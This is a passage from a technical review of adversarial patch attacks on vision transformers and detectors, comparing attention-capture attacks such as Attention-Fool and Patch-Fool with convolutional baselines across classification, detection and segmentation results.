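This setup favours the attacker, because the minus sign fixes in advance where the queries lie. In a real network, training determines both projections, and the clusters could overlap. Lovisotto and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of trained transformers for several images and found separate clusters, with the patch's key moving towards the queries under attack. But they chose attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer) with large changes for these plots, so the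 plots don't show how common the pattern is.

They also give reasons to expect it in general. Designers choose a high dimension anyway, and the normalisation step before each attention layer usually ends by adding a learned offset, so the inputs are not centred on zero. To measure the size of the weights, they computed the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^T$, the matrix that combines the query and key projections. This value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. They compared untrained and trained networks, using ViT-B, the base-sized version of the original vision transformer, and DeiT-B, which has nearly the same architecture but a different training procedure.

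| Layer | Untrained ViT-B or DeiT-B | Trained ViT-B | Trained DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 |

Training produces large weights, as measured by their largest singular value. But that value describes only the most sensitive direction, and the attacker may not be able to move the patch's token along it. It is also a poor guide to which model is more vulnerable, since DeiT-B has much larger values than ViT-B in all six layers but withstood the attacks better.

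### Why ordinary attacks make little use of it

If trained transformers are so open to capture, one would expect any gradient-based attack to find it. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that the gradient mostly points elsewhere. An attention layer multiplies a matrix of weights A by values computed from the tokens X, so by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla (AX) = (\nabla A)\,X + A\,(\nabla X)$$

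The left-hand term is the change in the output due to changes in the attention weights, and the right-hand term is the change due to the values, with the weights held fixed. In trained models, the left-hand term was typically about 20 times smaller than the right-hand one. A gradient-based attack therefore optimizes the patch almost as if the weights were constant, mainly by changing what the patch's token contributes through its value.

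The table of leads shows why. The slope of the attention weight a with respect to the score is a(1 − a). This is about 0.001 when all 1,024 scores are equal and 0.25, or 256 times as steep, when the patch already has half the weight. On a clean image, the attacker starts on the flat part of the curve. Raising the score by 1 increases the patch's weight from 0.1% to less than 0.3%, which barely changes the model's output, even though raising it by 8 would change the output drastically. A gradient only describes small steps, so it doesn't reveal the effect of the larger increase.

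The factor of 20 is typical, but the ratio varies widely. Over 100 images, the median ratio was between about 0.03 and 0.08 in the first eight layers of the ViT and DeiT models, but ranged from 0.10 to 0.47 in the last layer. In the first encoder layer of DETR, an object detector, it was 0.21. Even an ordinary attack can therefore affect the weights somewhat, mainly in late layers.

This kind of attention generally has flat regions next to steep ones. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed et al., 2026) cites a theorem by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih that dot-product self-attention is not globally Lipschitz, meaning that no fixed number bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. A convolution does have such a bound, because its weights don't depend on the image. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all possible inputs, which real images may never produce.

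### Aiming at scores or at weights

An attacker can get around the weak gradient by adding a loss term that directly rewards capturing attention. In Attention-Fool, Lovisotto and colleagues' version, this term is the average pre-softmax score between the queries and the patch's key. Raising a score by 1 always adds the same amount to this average, so the gradient is as useful on the flat part of the curve as on the steep part. The attack only needs to capture some of the heads, so when it combines the scores from all heads and layers, it gives the most weight to the heads where it is already succeeding.

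*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; not the group behind DANet) introduced a similar attack at the same time. Its extra term is the sum of the attention weights after the softmax. This is closer to what the attacker wants, but the gradient for each weight a contains the factor a(1 − a), so it is weakest at the start of the search, when a is near zero.

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two terms with the same optimiser and patch position. ViT-B's accuracy was 17.5% under the Patch-Fool loss and 0.1% under their own. It was 3.1% under the ordinary loss with no attention term, so the Patch-Fool term weakened the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues developed the rival method, so their comparison deserves some suspicion, but the *Patch-Fool* experiments show a similar problem. Adding the attention term to the ordinary loss left DeiT-B with 63.5% accuracy, compared with 22.1% without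 the term. The term helped only after Fu and colleagues changed how they combined the two gradients so that they no longer conflicted, which lowered accuracy to 19.0%.

Jayasundara and colleagues later tested the same choice by attacking the DETR detector with faint noise over the whole image, using a loss that pushed the attention towards a chosen wrong pattern. Applying the loss to the scores lowered detection from 42.1 to 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 100, while applying it to the weights lowered detection to 7.96. With a second wrong pattern, the results were 1.28 and 7.45 respectively. These results support the argument about the softmax for a different type of attack.

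### What it does to image classifiers

The main experiment of Lovisotto and colleagues used 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. The patch was a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner, placed so that it covered exactly one token. It took up 0.5% of a 224-by-224 image and 0.17% of the 384-by-384 images that some of the models use. The attacker had white-box access, ran 250 steps for each image and only needed to cause some wrong answer. A repeat of the experiment put the patch at the centre. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly:

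| Model | Clean | Corner, ordinary loss | Corner, with Attention-Fool | Centre, ordinary loss | Centre, with Attention-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – | 31.1 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 11.7 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 |

The attack cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85% to almost zero, while ResNet50, the convolutional model, still classified about half of the attacked images correctly. Most of this gap appears even when both models are attacked with the same ordinary loss, which leaves ResNet50 46 points ahead. The Attention-Fool loss adds another 3 points. Comparing the models under the ordinary loss is also fairer, since nobody designed a special loss to target ResNet50's weaknesses.

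Placing the patch in the corner also makes ResNet50 look more robust. Its score falls by 18 points when the patch moves to the centre, while the transformers' scores change little. This fits the work on effective receptive fields, since few parts of the picture are near the corner. ViT-B and DeiT-B are still clearly weaker than ResNet50 with a central patch, but DeiT-B's disadvantage shrinks from 32 points to 10 under the ordinary loss. DeiT-B-384 does better than ResNet50, but the patch covers only a third as much of its input.

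The attention loss did little to strengthen attacks on DeiT at the base size, and it even weakened the attack when the patch was at the centre of the larger image. Lovisotto and colleagues report that DeiT models tend to have smaller gradients through the attention weights than ViT models, and they link this to less effective patches. But if small gradients were all that protected DeiT-B, the attention loss should have helped especially there, because it was designed to avoid them. DeiT-B may be harder to capture, or the search may have missed a pattern that would capture it.

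The figures in the table also come from a version of Attention-Fool made for classifiers. It targets only the query of the class token, an extra token that the model uses to classify the image. A segmentation model has to label every position, so the version that targets all queries is the closer match. With the patch in the corner, that version lowered accuracy to 0.1% for ViT-B and 2.5% for ViT-B-384, but left DeiT-B at 19.3%, slightly higher than with no attention term.

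Capturing attention helps even less when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Lovisotto and colleagues tried to make the models predict a single fixed class. The ordinary loss succeeded on 42.7% of images for ViT-B and 75.2% for DeiT-B, and the attention loss changed these figures by at most two points. The success rate was 23.8% on ViT-B-384, compared with 38.9% on ResNet50. They suggest that the balance between the two parts of the loss may need adjusting for targeted attacks, and that the class they chose may not be typical.

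### The position and strength of the patch

Fu and colleagues let the attacker choose the patch's position. For DeiT, they put the patch over the token that received the most attention in the clean image, and for ResNet, where the gradient with respect to the pixels was largest. On 2,500 ImageNet images, with one 16-by-16 square and the ordinary loss, accuracy under attack was 6.3% for DeiT-S (a smaller DeiT) and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The largest models in the comparison, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, were almost equal, at 22.1% and 22.6%. With random positions, ResNet-152 had been about seven points better than DeiT-B, so a badly placed patch can make a convolutional network look safer than it is.

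They also varied how much the attacker could change the pixels inside the square. When each colour value could change by at most 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%, but at 128/255 DeiT-S kept only 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%. The number of pixels the attacker could alter had a similar effect. With about 25 of the square's 256 pixels, DeiT-S was 12 points better than ResNet-50, and with nearly all of them it was 16 points worse.

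This reversal is what we would expect from the softmax arithmetic, since a key gains almost no attention from a small lead in score but takes most of the attention with a large one. Fu and colleagues didn't measure scores, so the match is only suggestive. Their example attention maps of DeiT-S barely change under faint whole-image noise but change visibly under a strong patch.

Gu, Tresp and Qin found a similar difference in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021). DeiT was more robust than ResNet when a square of the image had natural corruption, such as blur or static, but much more vulnerable when an attacker designed the square. According to their analysis, self-attention gives little weight to naturally corrupted tokens but is easily misled by adversarial ones. This helps explain why early studies could report that vision transformers were the more robust kind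 of model, because many of them tested perturbations too weak to capture attention.

### DETR and the damage from one token

The strongest evidence that capture itself causes damage comes from DETR (Detection Transformer), which finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. Like DANet, DETR applies global self-attention to the feature grid of a ResNet backbone. It does so in a transformer encoder, with each grid position as one token.

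Lovisotto and colleagues placed patches of up to 64 by 64 pixels near the top left corner of 100 images from COCO, a standard detection dataset. The largest patch covered less than 0.64% of an image. The attacker wanted DETR to treat objects as background, and the attention loss aimed at a single token, out of at least 625, in the first encoder layer only. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. They left out all boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so a fall in the score reflects a remote effect. The results for the largest patch, with four versions of DETR, were:

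| Backbone | Clean | Ordinary loss | Both losses | Attention loss alone | Both losses, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 | 51.85 |
| ResNet50, finer grid | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 | 52.92 |
| ResNet101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 48.85 |
| ResNet101, finer grid | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 | 56.61 |

In the worst case, DETR's mAP fell from 54.41 to 2.07, so it missed nearly every object in the picture. With the plain ResNet50 backbone, mAP fell to 21.03, and the paper doesn't explain why the larger backbone is so much weaker.

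The column for the attention loss alone is the most informative, because there the attacker ignored the detector's output and only tried to draw attention to one token. This did more damage to all four versions than an attack aimed directly at the detections. With smaller patches, it was sometimes weaker than the direct attack, and it made no real difference for the plain ResNet50 version.

For the last column, Lovisotto and colleagues attacked with both losses, then replaced the target token with the one that the clean image produces at the same position. Most of the damage disappeared. When they did the same for patches made with the ordinary loss, the ResNet101 version recovered only from 31.76 to 33.35. The patch also alters neighbouring tokens, because the backbone's receptive fields overlap, but this control shows that nearly all of the harm from the Attention-Fool patch passes through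 the target token, and that ordinary patches do their harm in another way.

Replacing that token restores its value as well as its key, so the experiment doesn't show whether distant objects disappear because the token takes weight away from useful tokens or because it adds a harmful value to all of them. Restoring the token also undid nearly all the damage from patches made with the attention loss alone, bringing mAP back to between 50.71 and 57.11. The attacker optimised those patches only for the similarity between queries and key, so the loss of weight is the more likely cause, but an extreme key may well come with an extreme value. With both losses, the attacker also optimised the detector's output and could have made the value harmful on purpose.

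### How much concentration is normal

Few papers measure how much attention a patch captures; most just show a few attention maps. *DRIFT* (2026) gives figures for π0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The patch covered 3.5% of the tokens for one camera. In the clean scene, the token for "bowl", the object to grasp, gave this region 1.7% of its attention to that camera's image. With the patch in place, the share rose to between 28% and 33% over the first three steps of a failed attempt. These figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could reflect a moderate shift in every head or nearly complete capture of a third of them.

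Attention can also be highly concentrated in models that nobody has attacked. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how vision transformers produce tokens with unusually large vectors in uninformative parts of the background, and these tokens receive a lot of attention. One explanation is that a head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when the head has nothing to add to a token. Some designers add extra "register" tokens to the input to receive this weight.

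Trained transformers evidently produce score differences large enough for a few tokens to dominate attention, so an attacker doesn't need to push the scores outside their normal range. But a patch that draws a large share of the attention doesn't necessarily do any harm. A sink in the background, for example, is harmless if its value vector adds little to the output.

*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, argues that global attention can be protective. In its theoretical analysis, a token that spreads its attention over many others is harder to push in a chosen direction than one that relies on a few, because each source contributes only a small part of the result. The paper compares very concentrated attention to a convolutional network with a small receptive field. In its tests on brain scans, attacks were less effective on images where the model spread its attention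 more widely.

Global attention dilutes a patch's influence as long as the attention stays spread out. With equal weights over 1,024 tokens, a patch that covers one token controls 0.1% of the result, far less than in a small convolutional neighbourhood. A patch that captures attention removes this protection by increasing its own token's weight. The effect of global attention therefore depends on whether an attacker can raise the patch's attention score far enough above the scores of the other tokens. A defence that caps attention weights would preserve the dilution.

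Attention can also fail without any capture. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four wrong patterns of attention on DETR. The most damaging, in which each token that belongs to an object attends equally to the entire image, cut mAP from 42.1 to 0.97. Reversing the order of the scores, shuffling them, or moving the peak to the least relevant token left mAP between 1.28 and 2.58, while random noise of the same strength left it at 39.9. They conclude that the model is vulnerable to disrupted attention, whatever the pattern. However, their perturbation covers the whole image and has to change the backbone's features to change the attention, so part of the damage could come from the features themselves. A small patch may also be unable to produce most of these patterns, since it directly controls only its own keys.

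### Deformable attention

Lovisotto and colleagues tested only global attention based on products of queries and keys. They expected other mechanisms to suffer less from this weakness and left them to later work. Deformable attention is a good test, because it covers the whole image without comparing queries and keys. Each query reads the image at a few points, for example four, and the model predicts both the positions of these points and their weights from the query itself:

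$$\text{output}_q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\; x(p_q + \Delta p_{qk})$$

Here $p_q$ is the query's own position, $\Delta p_{qk}$ is the offset to its $k$-th reading point, $x$ gives the features at that point, and the $K$ weights sum to 1. A patch can't draw a query's attention by making its key more similar to the query. If none of the query's reading points falls on the patch, the patch has exactly zero weight in that layer.

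In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier attention attacks fail against Deformable DETR, a version of DETR with this mechanism. On COCO images, average precision was about 0.50 without an attack and stayed between roughly 0.41 and 0.49 under the older attack, according to the paper's supplement. The preprint, *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), explains that this older attack was their own adaptation, mostly of Attention-Fool with some elements of Patch-Fool, so the result depends on how well they adapted it.

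Alam and colleagues attacked deformable attention by moving its reading points rather than raising a key's similarity. In their most effective attack, one patch shifts the points of many queries towards a second patch, which carries a pattern designed to spoil the detections. Together the two patches covered less than 1% of the image and reduced average precision to 0. A single patch that attracted the reading points to itself worked nearly as well. They optimised the patches on 360 images and tested them on only 40 others, but the drop is too large to be an accident of the sample.

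The same method worked on a system that combines seven cameras to locate pedestrians. Queries from one camera's view can attend to points in all the others, so patches in some of the views damaged the combined result. Detection accuracy fell to 0 when all seven views contained patches.

Jayasundara and colleagues reached a similar result with faint noise. They left the sampling points alone and pushed the attention weights towards a wrong pattern. The detector DINO, which uses deformable attention and was tested with a Swin backbone, fell from 56.8 to 1.44 mAP. Capture by one key that outscores a thousand others is therefore possible only in attention that compares queries with keys. But when the image's content affects where a model draws distant information from, an attacker can have other ways to influence that selection.

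## From captured attention to wrong labels across the image

Attention capture happens inside the network, but an attacker wants wrong labels in the output. The argument that global self-attention makes segmentation models more vulnerable gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. An adversarial patch can make queries from all over the image give most of their attention weight to its tokens.
2. The tokens that these queries belong to then take on the patch's values.
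3. A segmentation head reads a label from every position, so every altered position can show an error.
4. In a network without attention, positions far from the patch depend on it only weakly.

If all four hold, global self-attention lets a patch affect more of the label map. The numbered version of this argument is a reconstruction. Yuan and colleagues give a shorter version, in which an attacker uses the attention matrix to make a small "dirty patch" more important to other positions, so that its influence spreads globally.

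The claim about networks without attention fits FCN but is too broad. Nakka and Salzmann's attacks from a distance worked on PSPNet and U-Net, neither of which uses attention. At best, the argument supports the conclusion that global attention is more vulnerable to patches than convolution without any module for image-wide context.

The evidence for capture is also weaker in segmentation models than in classifiers. Yuan and colleagues show attention maps for a few attacked images, in which the patch's influence covers the whole picture, whatever each region contains. But they describe these maps as the attention of the feature at the patch's location "to all locations in the image". The maps may therefore show the weights that the patch's queries give to other tokens, whereas capture concerns the weights that other tokens' queries give to the patch.

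Their attack results also don't show whether captured attention causes the wrong labels. Against a DeiT backbone with a UPerNet head, an ordinary gradient attack reached a target mIoU of 81.64% on the Permute map, and Attention-Fool, which directly rewards capturing attention, reached 80.93%. Either the ordinary attack already captures enough attention to succeed, or it succeeds in some other way.

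### What a captured token receives

Capture doesn't erase what a token already contained, because each transformer layer adds the output of attention to the token's old vector. With x for the old vector, a for the weight on the patch, $v_p$ for the patch's value and $\bar{v}$ for the weighted average of all the other values, the new vector is

$$x' = x + a\,v_p + (1 - a)\,\bar{v}$$

If the same position had almost no weight in the clean image, the attack changes the result by $a(v_p - \bar{v})$. The token gains the patch's value and loses most of the context it would have received from the rest of the image, so even a patch with a value of zero could do harm.

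Suppose a token's old vector is (3, 0), where the first entry stands for "road" and the second for "sky", and the label is whichever entry is larger. The other tokens supply the value (1, 0), the patch supplies (0, 2), and the token gives the patch 0.84 of its weight. One layer of attention turns (3, 0) into (3.16, 1.68), which is still road. If a second layer does the same, the result is (3.32, 3.36), and the label changes to sky. The old content, which the residual connection carries forward, delays the error here but doesn't prevent it. (A real transformer also passes each token through a small network between these steps, which can strengthen or weaken the change.)

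A loss that rewards capturing attention doesn't necessarily cause more errors. Lovisotto and colleagues aimed their attention loss at one layer of ViT-B at a time. Aiming at the first layer lowered the classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, but aiming at the second left it at 39.1%, compared with 3.1% for an attack with no attention term. The search may have failed to capture much attention in the second layer, or it may have succeeded and the capture did little harm.

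A patch can also cause errors without capturing attention, by changing the values of its tokens while their weights stay about the same. If attention is spread evenly, this has little effect for a patch that covers one token out of 1,024. But a patch of 150 by 150 pixels, the size that Yuan and colleagues mostly use, has the area of about 88 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In a 512-by-512 image, it would hold 8.6% of the weight even if the attacker did not raise any attention scores. The small gradients through the attention weights suggest that gradient-based attacks tend to change the values instead. Lovisotto and colleagues also report successful attacks on DeiT-B in which the attention map of the last layer barely changed, though the patch may have captured attention in earlier layers.

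### One push and many different labels

If a single token captures every query in one attention head, every position receives the same value vector, though some may receive more of it than others. This could explain an attack that makes the model label the whole image "sky", but it cannot by itself explain the attacks of Yuan and colleagues, which impose different labels in different places and reached a target mIoU of 79.16% for Permute and 85.11% for Strip on the DeiT model.

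A small calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how restrictive a shared push is. Suppose it arrives just before the final layer of the head, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. The push then adds the same bonus to a given class at every position. Let the clean scores for two absent classes be as follows:

| | Bed | Piano |
|---|---|---|
| Road positions | 1 | 3 |
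| Sky positions | 0 | 1 |

No pair of bonuses can turn road into bed and sky into piano. The road positions become bed only if the bonus for bed exceeds the bonus for piano by more than 2; otherwise they become piano. The sky positions become piano only if that difference is less than 1; otherwise they become bed. The opposite pairing is possible, since a difference of 1.5 turns road into piano and sky into bed.

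With k regions and k new classes, a shared push can produce only the pairing whose clean scores have the highest total. Five regions allow 120 possible pairings, but Permute picks the new classes at random. Strip is harder still because its horizontal bands can cut through a single stretch of road, and positions with nearly the same features then need different labels.

The attacker therefore needs a way to affect positions differently, and a transformer provides several. Each head has its own values, so a patch can shift other tokens in different directions through different heads and layers. A patch that covers dozens of tokens can use one to attract queries from the road and another for queries from the sky. If the patch adds a vector to other tokens in an early layer, later layers can turn that same vector into different labels, depending on what each token already contains. For Strip,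 the network could use the position codes it adds to the tokens. We can't distinguish these routes by target mIoU alone, but all of them are more complicated than a single token that every query attends to.

A poorly chosen loss can make a segmentation transformer look almost immune to an attack that tries to relabel one object. *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses a mask in the loss to focus the optimization on the area the object occupies. Without the mask, attacks in one scenario succeeded 87.8% of the time on DeepLabV3 but only 10.7% on SegFormer and 8.54% on SETR, both of which are transformers. With the mask, the rates were 90.3%, 83.1% and 83.0%.

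Even with the mask, the convolutional model was the easiest of the three to attack in this scenario and two others, which counts against the argument's conclusion. But the success rates don't separate objects beside the patch from objects far from it, so they are weak evidence about remote effects.

### Reach and weighting

Global self-attention differs from ordinary convolution in two ways that people often run together. One is reach: a position can draw on the whole image in a single layer. The other is input-dependent weighting: the image itself determines how much each source counts. A thought experiment separates them. Keep everything else in a network the same and change only the operation that mixes information between positions:

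| | Weights fixed after training | Weights computed from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby positions only | Convolution | Attention inside a window |
| All positions | Averaging over the image, as in PSPNet | Global self-attention |

Global self-attention lets a patch increase its own share of the average at every position in the image. With image-wide averaging, a patch also affects every position but can't increase its share. Attention inside a window lets the patch increase its share only at positions in that window.

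The difference in a single layer is easy to bound, though this too is a calculation of its own and not a result from the literature. Take n value vectors, none longer than B, of which the attacker controls m. Each of the m vectors can move by at most 2B, from one extreme to the opposite one, so the plain average of all n moves by at most

$$\frac{2Bm}{n}$$

Under attention, let the patch's total weight rise from $a_0$ to a, while its average value changes from v to v′. The values outside the patch keep their average, $\bar{v}$, because their weights all shrink by the same factor. The output then moves by

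$$\big\| a v' - a_0 v - (a - a_0)\bar{v} \big\| \;\le\; aB + a_0 B + (a - a_0)B \;=\; 2aB$$

Under attention, the limit depends on the patch's share of the attention, a, instead of its share of the area, m/n. For a patch covering one token out of 1,024, the limit is 0.002B under averaging, but B under attention if the patch receives half the weight. As that weight approaches 1, the limit approaches 2B, regardless of the number of other tokens.

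The advantage of capturing attention shrinks as the patch grows. When the patch covers 88 of the 1,024 tokens, averaging already allows a movement of 0.17B, so full capture allows only about 12 times as much, compared with 1,024 times for a single token. If weighting matters, the gap between averaging and attention should therefore be widest for small patches. PSPNet and PSANet fit this pattern. Under Nakka and Salzmann's universal patch, PSANet did far worse than PSPNet when the patch was small and only slightly worse when it was large. DANet, which has true query-key attention, does not fit the pattern.

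Both limits apply to a single layer and assume that no value is longer than B. In a transformer, the normalisation before each attention layer enforces such a limit, but the features that PSPNet averages have no fixed maximum. A small movement may also be enough to change a label if the two highest class scores are close, and later layers can amplify it. The calculation shows that attention allows the patch to cause a larger movement, which an attacker may not need.

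### One designed square against many corrupted ones

The cleanest test of input-dependent weighting uses image classifiers and comes from Gu, Tresp and Qin's *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* Because differences in training could be mistaken for differences in architecture, they trained ResNet50 with exactly the same procedure as DeiT-small, and ResNet18 with the same procedure as DeiT-tiny. The models in each pair are similar in size and accuracy.

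They then damaged some of the 196 squares that make up the image, each 16 by 16 pixels. For natural corruption, they applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity to randomly chosen squares. For adversarial patches, an attacker with white-box access optimised the pixels over 10,000 steps. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the percentage of images that both models classified correctly at first and that the model in question then got wrong:

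| Model | 32 corrupted squares | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial square | 2 adversarial | 4 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |

A single square adversarial patch did more damage to DeiT-small than severe corruption of the entire image, while the corruption did more damage to ResNet50. Input-dependent weighting can explain both results.

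The measurements of where the attention goes are less clear. Gu and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. For DeiT-small, the largest gradient in the image was inside the adversarial patch 8.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% for ResNet50. The patch covered 0.5% of the image and accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet50. Its share of the gradient in DeiT-small was therefore about four times its share of the area, but still a small part of the total. When they derive a defence that smooths the attention weights, Gu and colleagues assume that the weight on the patch is close to 1. The gradients neither confirm this nor rule it out, because they measure the effect of tiny pixel changes on the class score rather than the attention weights.

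The position of the patch hardly mattered for DeiT, as in the experiments of Lovisotto and colleagues. The fooling rate for DeiT-tiny was mostly between 50% and 70% wherever the patch was, whereas for ResNet18 it ranged from 17% in some corners to 60% near the centre. The ResNet pattern persisted on images whose main object was in a corner, so it reflects the architecture rather than photographers' tendency to centre the main object. One would expect position to matter little for DeiT if every token can draw on every other token equally easily.

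Alignment, however, mattered a lot. The attack covered exactly one of the squares that DeiT turns into tokens. When the patch could lie across several squares, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above that of ResNet50. An attacker with a printed sticker can't control this alignment, but it should matter less in segmentation, since a patch of 150 by 150 pixels covers dozens of whole squares wherever it lies.

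One result from Gu and colleagues conflicts with the earlier softmax explanation. When the attacker could change the colours by only about 3% of their range, the square fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet18 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues, the developers of Patch-Fool, had found ResNets easier to fool than transformers under a similar limit, as the softmax arithmetic would suggest. The two studies used different model sizes, and only Gu and colleagues trained both architectures the same way, so Fu and colleagues' result may partly reflect how the ResNets were trained rather than the softmax.

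MLP-Mixer is the most useful comparison for the thought experiment because it has global reach without attention. Like a vision transformer, it cuts the image into squares and mixes information across all of them, but its mixing weights are fixed after training. Its fooling rate was 31.36%, about the same as ResNet50's and half of DeiT-small's. Global reach alone did not make the classifier more vulnerable, which supports the view that the weighting matters.

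The gap may also come partly from DeiT's class token. DeiT classifies the image from this single token, so a patch that captures its query can change the answer. MLP-Mixer has no class token. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reports that replacing DeiT's class token with an average over all tokens raised accuracy under a weak whole-image attack from 22.3% to 28.4%. If the same holds for patches, the class token accounts for some of DeiT's disadvantage. That part would not carry over to segmentation models, which predict a label at every position.

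### Noise over the whole image

Most of the studies that found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks perturbed every pixel slightly. Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues did this for segmentation in *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers on Dense Prediction Tasks* (2022). They attached the same simple head to DeiT and convolutional backbones and trained the models on COCO-Stuff, which has 172 classes. On clean images, the mIoU was 39.79% with DeiT-S and 35.18% with ResNet-50. Averaged over 15 natural corruptions, the scores fell to 30.1% and 21.4% respectively, so the gap almost doubled.

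Another experiment used faint adversarial noise to try to make the models swap the labels "person" and "car". The IoU for cars fell by 21% of its original value with DeiT-S and by 50% with ResNet-50. But when the noise only had to cause any kind of error, the convolutional segmentation models were more robust at high attack strengths. The paper's conclusion that transformers are more robust to adversarial attacks leaves out this exception.

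Jeeveswaran and colleagues credit the global receptive field, which lets a position draw on distant regions when its own surroundings are corrupted. Yuan and colleagues blame the same property for spreading a patch's effect. Both can be right, because access to distant regions helps a position recover when noise spoils some regions more than others, but does harm when an attacker controls one distant region and makes it dominate.

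Mao and colleagues restricted the attention of a small DeiT classifier to local windows and concluded that this may harm robustness. After a single-step attack with very faint noise, accuracy was 22.3% with global attention and 21.0% with windows. But the windows had also lowered clean accuracy from 72.2% to 69.1%, so both versions kept about 30% of their original accuracy. Under a stronger attack with five steps, the windowed version did better, with 9.0% accuracy against 6.2% for global attention, though this result appears only in the appendix. The windowed version was clearly worse on natural corruption, but its disadvantage against adversarial noise is too small and inconsistent to count against the claim about patches.

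Training matters at least as much in these comparisons. In the same tables, one ResNet-50 kept 12.2% accuracy under the single-step attack, another with the same size and compute kept 36.3%, and DeiT-S kept 40.7%. Comparing DeiT-S with only the weaker ResNet-50 would suggest a large advantage for transformers, but most of it would be due to something other than attention.

Yuan and colleagues noted that their results seem to contradict those of Mao and colleagues, and attributed the difference to both the type of attack (patch or whole-image noise) and the task (segmentation or classification). In other experiments, transformers were mostly more robust than convolutional networks against whole-image perturbations in both segmentation and classification, but Gu and colleagues found them less robust against patches in classification. Changing the type of attack is therefore enough to reverse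 the ranking, even when the task stays the same.

A patch's effect has to spread through the network, unlike that of whole-image noise, so a model's rank against whole-image attacks is a poor guide to its rank against patches. This applies even to large modern comparisons such as *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which tests segmentation models on three datasets with several adversarial attacks that spread small changes over the image.

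### One decision or a quarter of a million

Segmentation does change what counts as damage, because an attack can make part of the output wrong. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 262,144 labels, and an attacker who alters a tenth of the positions can make a tenth of those labels wrong. The same changes might leave a classifier's single answer intact. However, in experiments on the classifier DeiT, four small squares covering about 2% of the image fooled it every time. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that a patch may not matter much to a classifier because it can rely on key areas elsewhere.

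A classifier with a class token is in one respect easier to attack than a segmentation model, because the attacker needs to change only one decision and can concentrate on one query. To ruin a whole label map, the attacker has to change the features at thousands of positions, each by enough to overcome the correct class's lead there. Total damage should therefore be harder to cause in segmentation, although partial damage is easier.

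A patch can still make a model mislabel nearly the whole image. Yuan and colleagues attacked SegFormer, which they class as a model with global attention, and measured accuracy only on pixels outside the patch. Pixel accuracy fell from 82.10% on clean images to 7.57% under Permute and 3.63% under Strip.

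## Whether Swin is a case of global attention

The usual illustration of the claim is an attack on Swin, even though Swin's attention is windowed. The attack comes from a paper by Yatsura and colleagues that is mainly about a defence.

### A patch on a car window

They took a street scene from ADE20K and placed a patch covering 1% of the image on the rear window of a car. Starting from random colours, they ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size that began at 0.01 and shrank during the search. At each pixel the search tried to raise a multi-margin loss, which in its usual form is

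$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c \neq y} \max(0,\; 1 - z_y + z_c)$$

where C is the number of classes, y is the correct class and $z_c$ is the model's score for class c. A wrong class contributes to the loss once its score comes within 1 of the correct class's score, so raising the loss pushes wrong classes past the right one. By the end, the patch had changed the predicted labels over what they call "a big part of the image".

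This attack was fairly simple: the patch stayed in one place, the search had only one starting point, and the loss keeps rising at pixels that are already wrong, so the search can waste steps on them. A better attack might have changed more labels. There is little doubt, then, that a small patch can change the labels Swin gives to distant pixels.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence about the cause, because it uses single images and Yatsura and colleagues did not run the same attack on a convolutional model. They never say that Swin's attention is global, but the Swin example comes right after their hedged sentence about global self-attention, so a reader could easily assume that it is. They contrast transformers with CNN-based models that have a localised receptive field, but cite Zhao and colleagues, whose PSPNet averages features over the whole image.

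### Windows, shifts and merging

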